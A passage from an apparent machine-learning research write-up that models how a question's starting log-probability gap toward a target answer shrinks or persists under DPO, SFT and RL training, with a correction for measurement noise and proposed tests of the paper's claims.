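A simple equation can summarize the results. Let $g_0$ be a question's starting gap in favor of the target answer, and $g_t$ the gap after $t$ training examples. Then fit

$$g_t = \lambda_t\, g_0 + m_t,$$

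where $\lambda_t$ is the share of the starting gap that survives and $m_t$ is the shift that all the questions have in common. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.6 and $m_t$ is 2 nats, an answer that starts 5 nats behind ends 1 nat behind, while one that starts 3 nats behind ends 0.2 nats ahead.

The training methods should give different values of $\lambda_t$, so a single correlation that mixes them would not describe any of them. Ideal DPO adds the same amount to every gap, whatever its starting size, so $\lambda_t$ would be 1. SFT that fully learns a balanced dataset removes the starting gap, so $\lambda_t$ would be 0. SFT that only shrinks the gap, as in Shen and colleagues' chess models, would give a value between 0 and 1. RL that only sharpened the model would give a value above 1.

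Random error in $g_0$ makes $\lambda_t$ look smaller than it is, which is another reason to measure the gap twice. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, a true $\lambda_t$ of 1 will appear as about 0.8, and dividing the estimate by the correlation corrects it.

The endpoint claim would hold if adding the starting gap to the data-based forecast reduced its error on the held-out questions. The claim about how much training is needed would hold if answers that start further behind needed more examples to overtake their rivals. To test the limit claim, the researchers would have to continue any run that leveled off, perhaps for ten times as long. If the target answer still trailed after RL but SFT had moved it ahead, the limit would apply to RL rather than to the base model.
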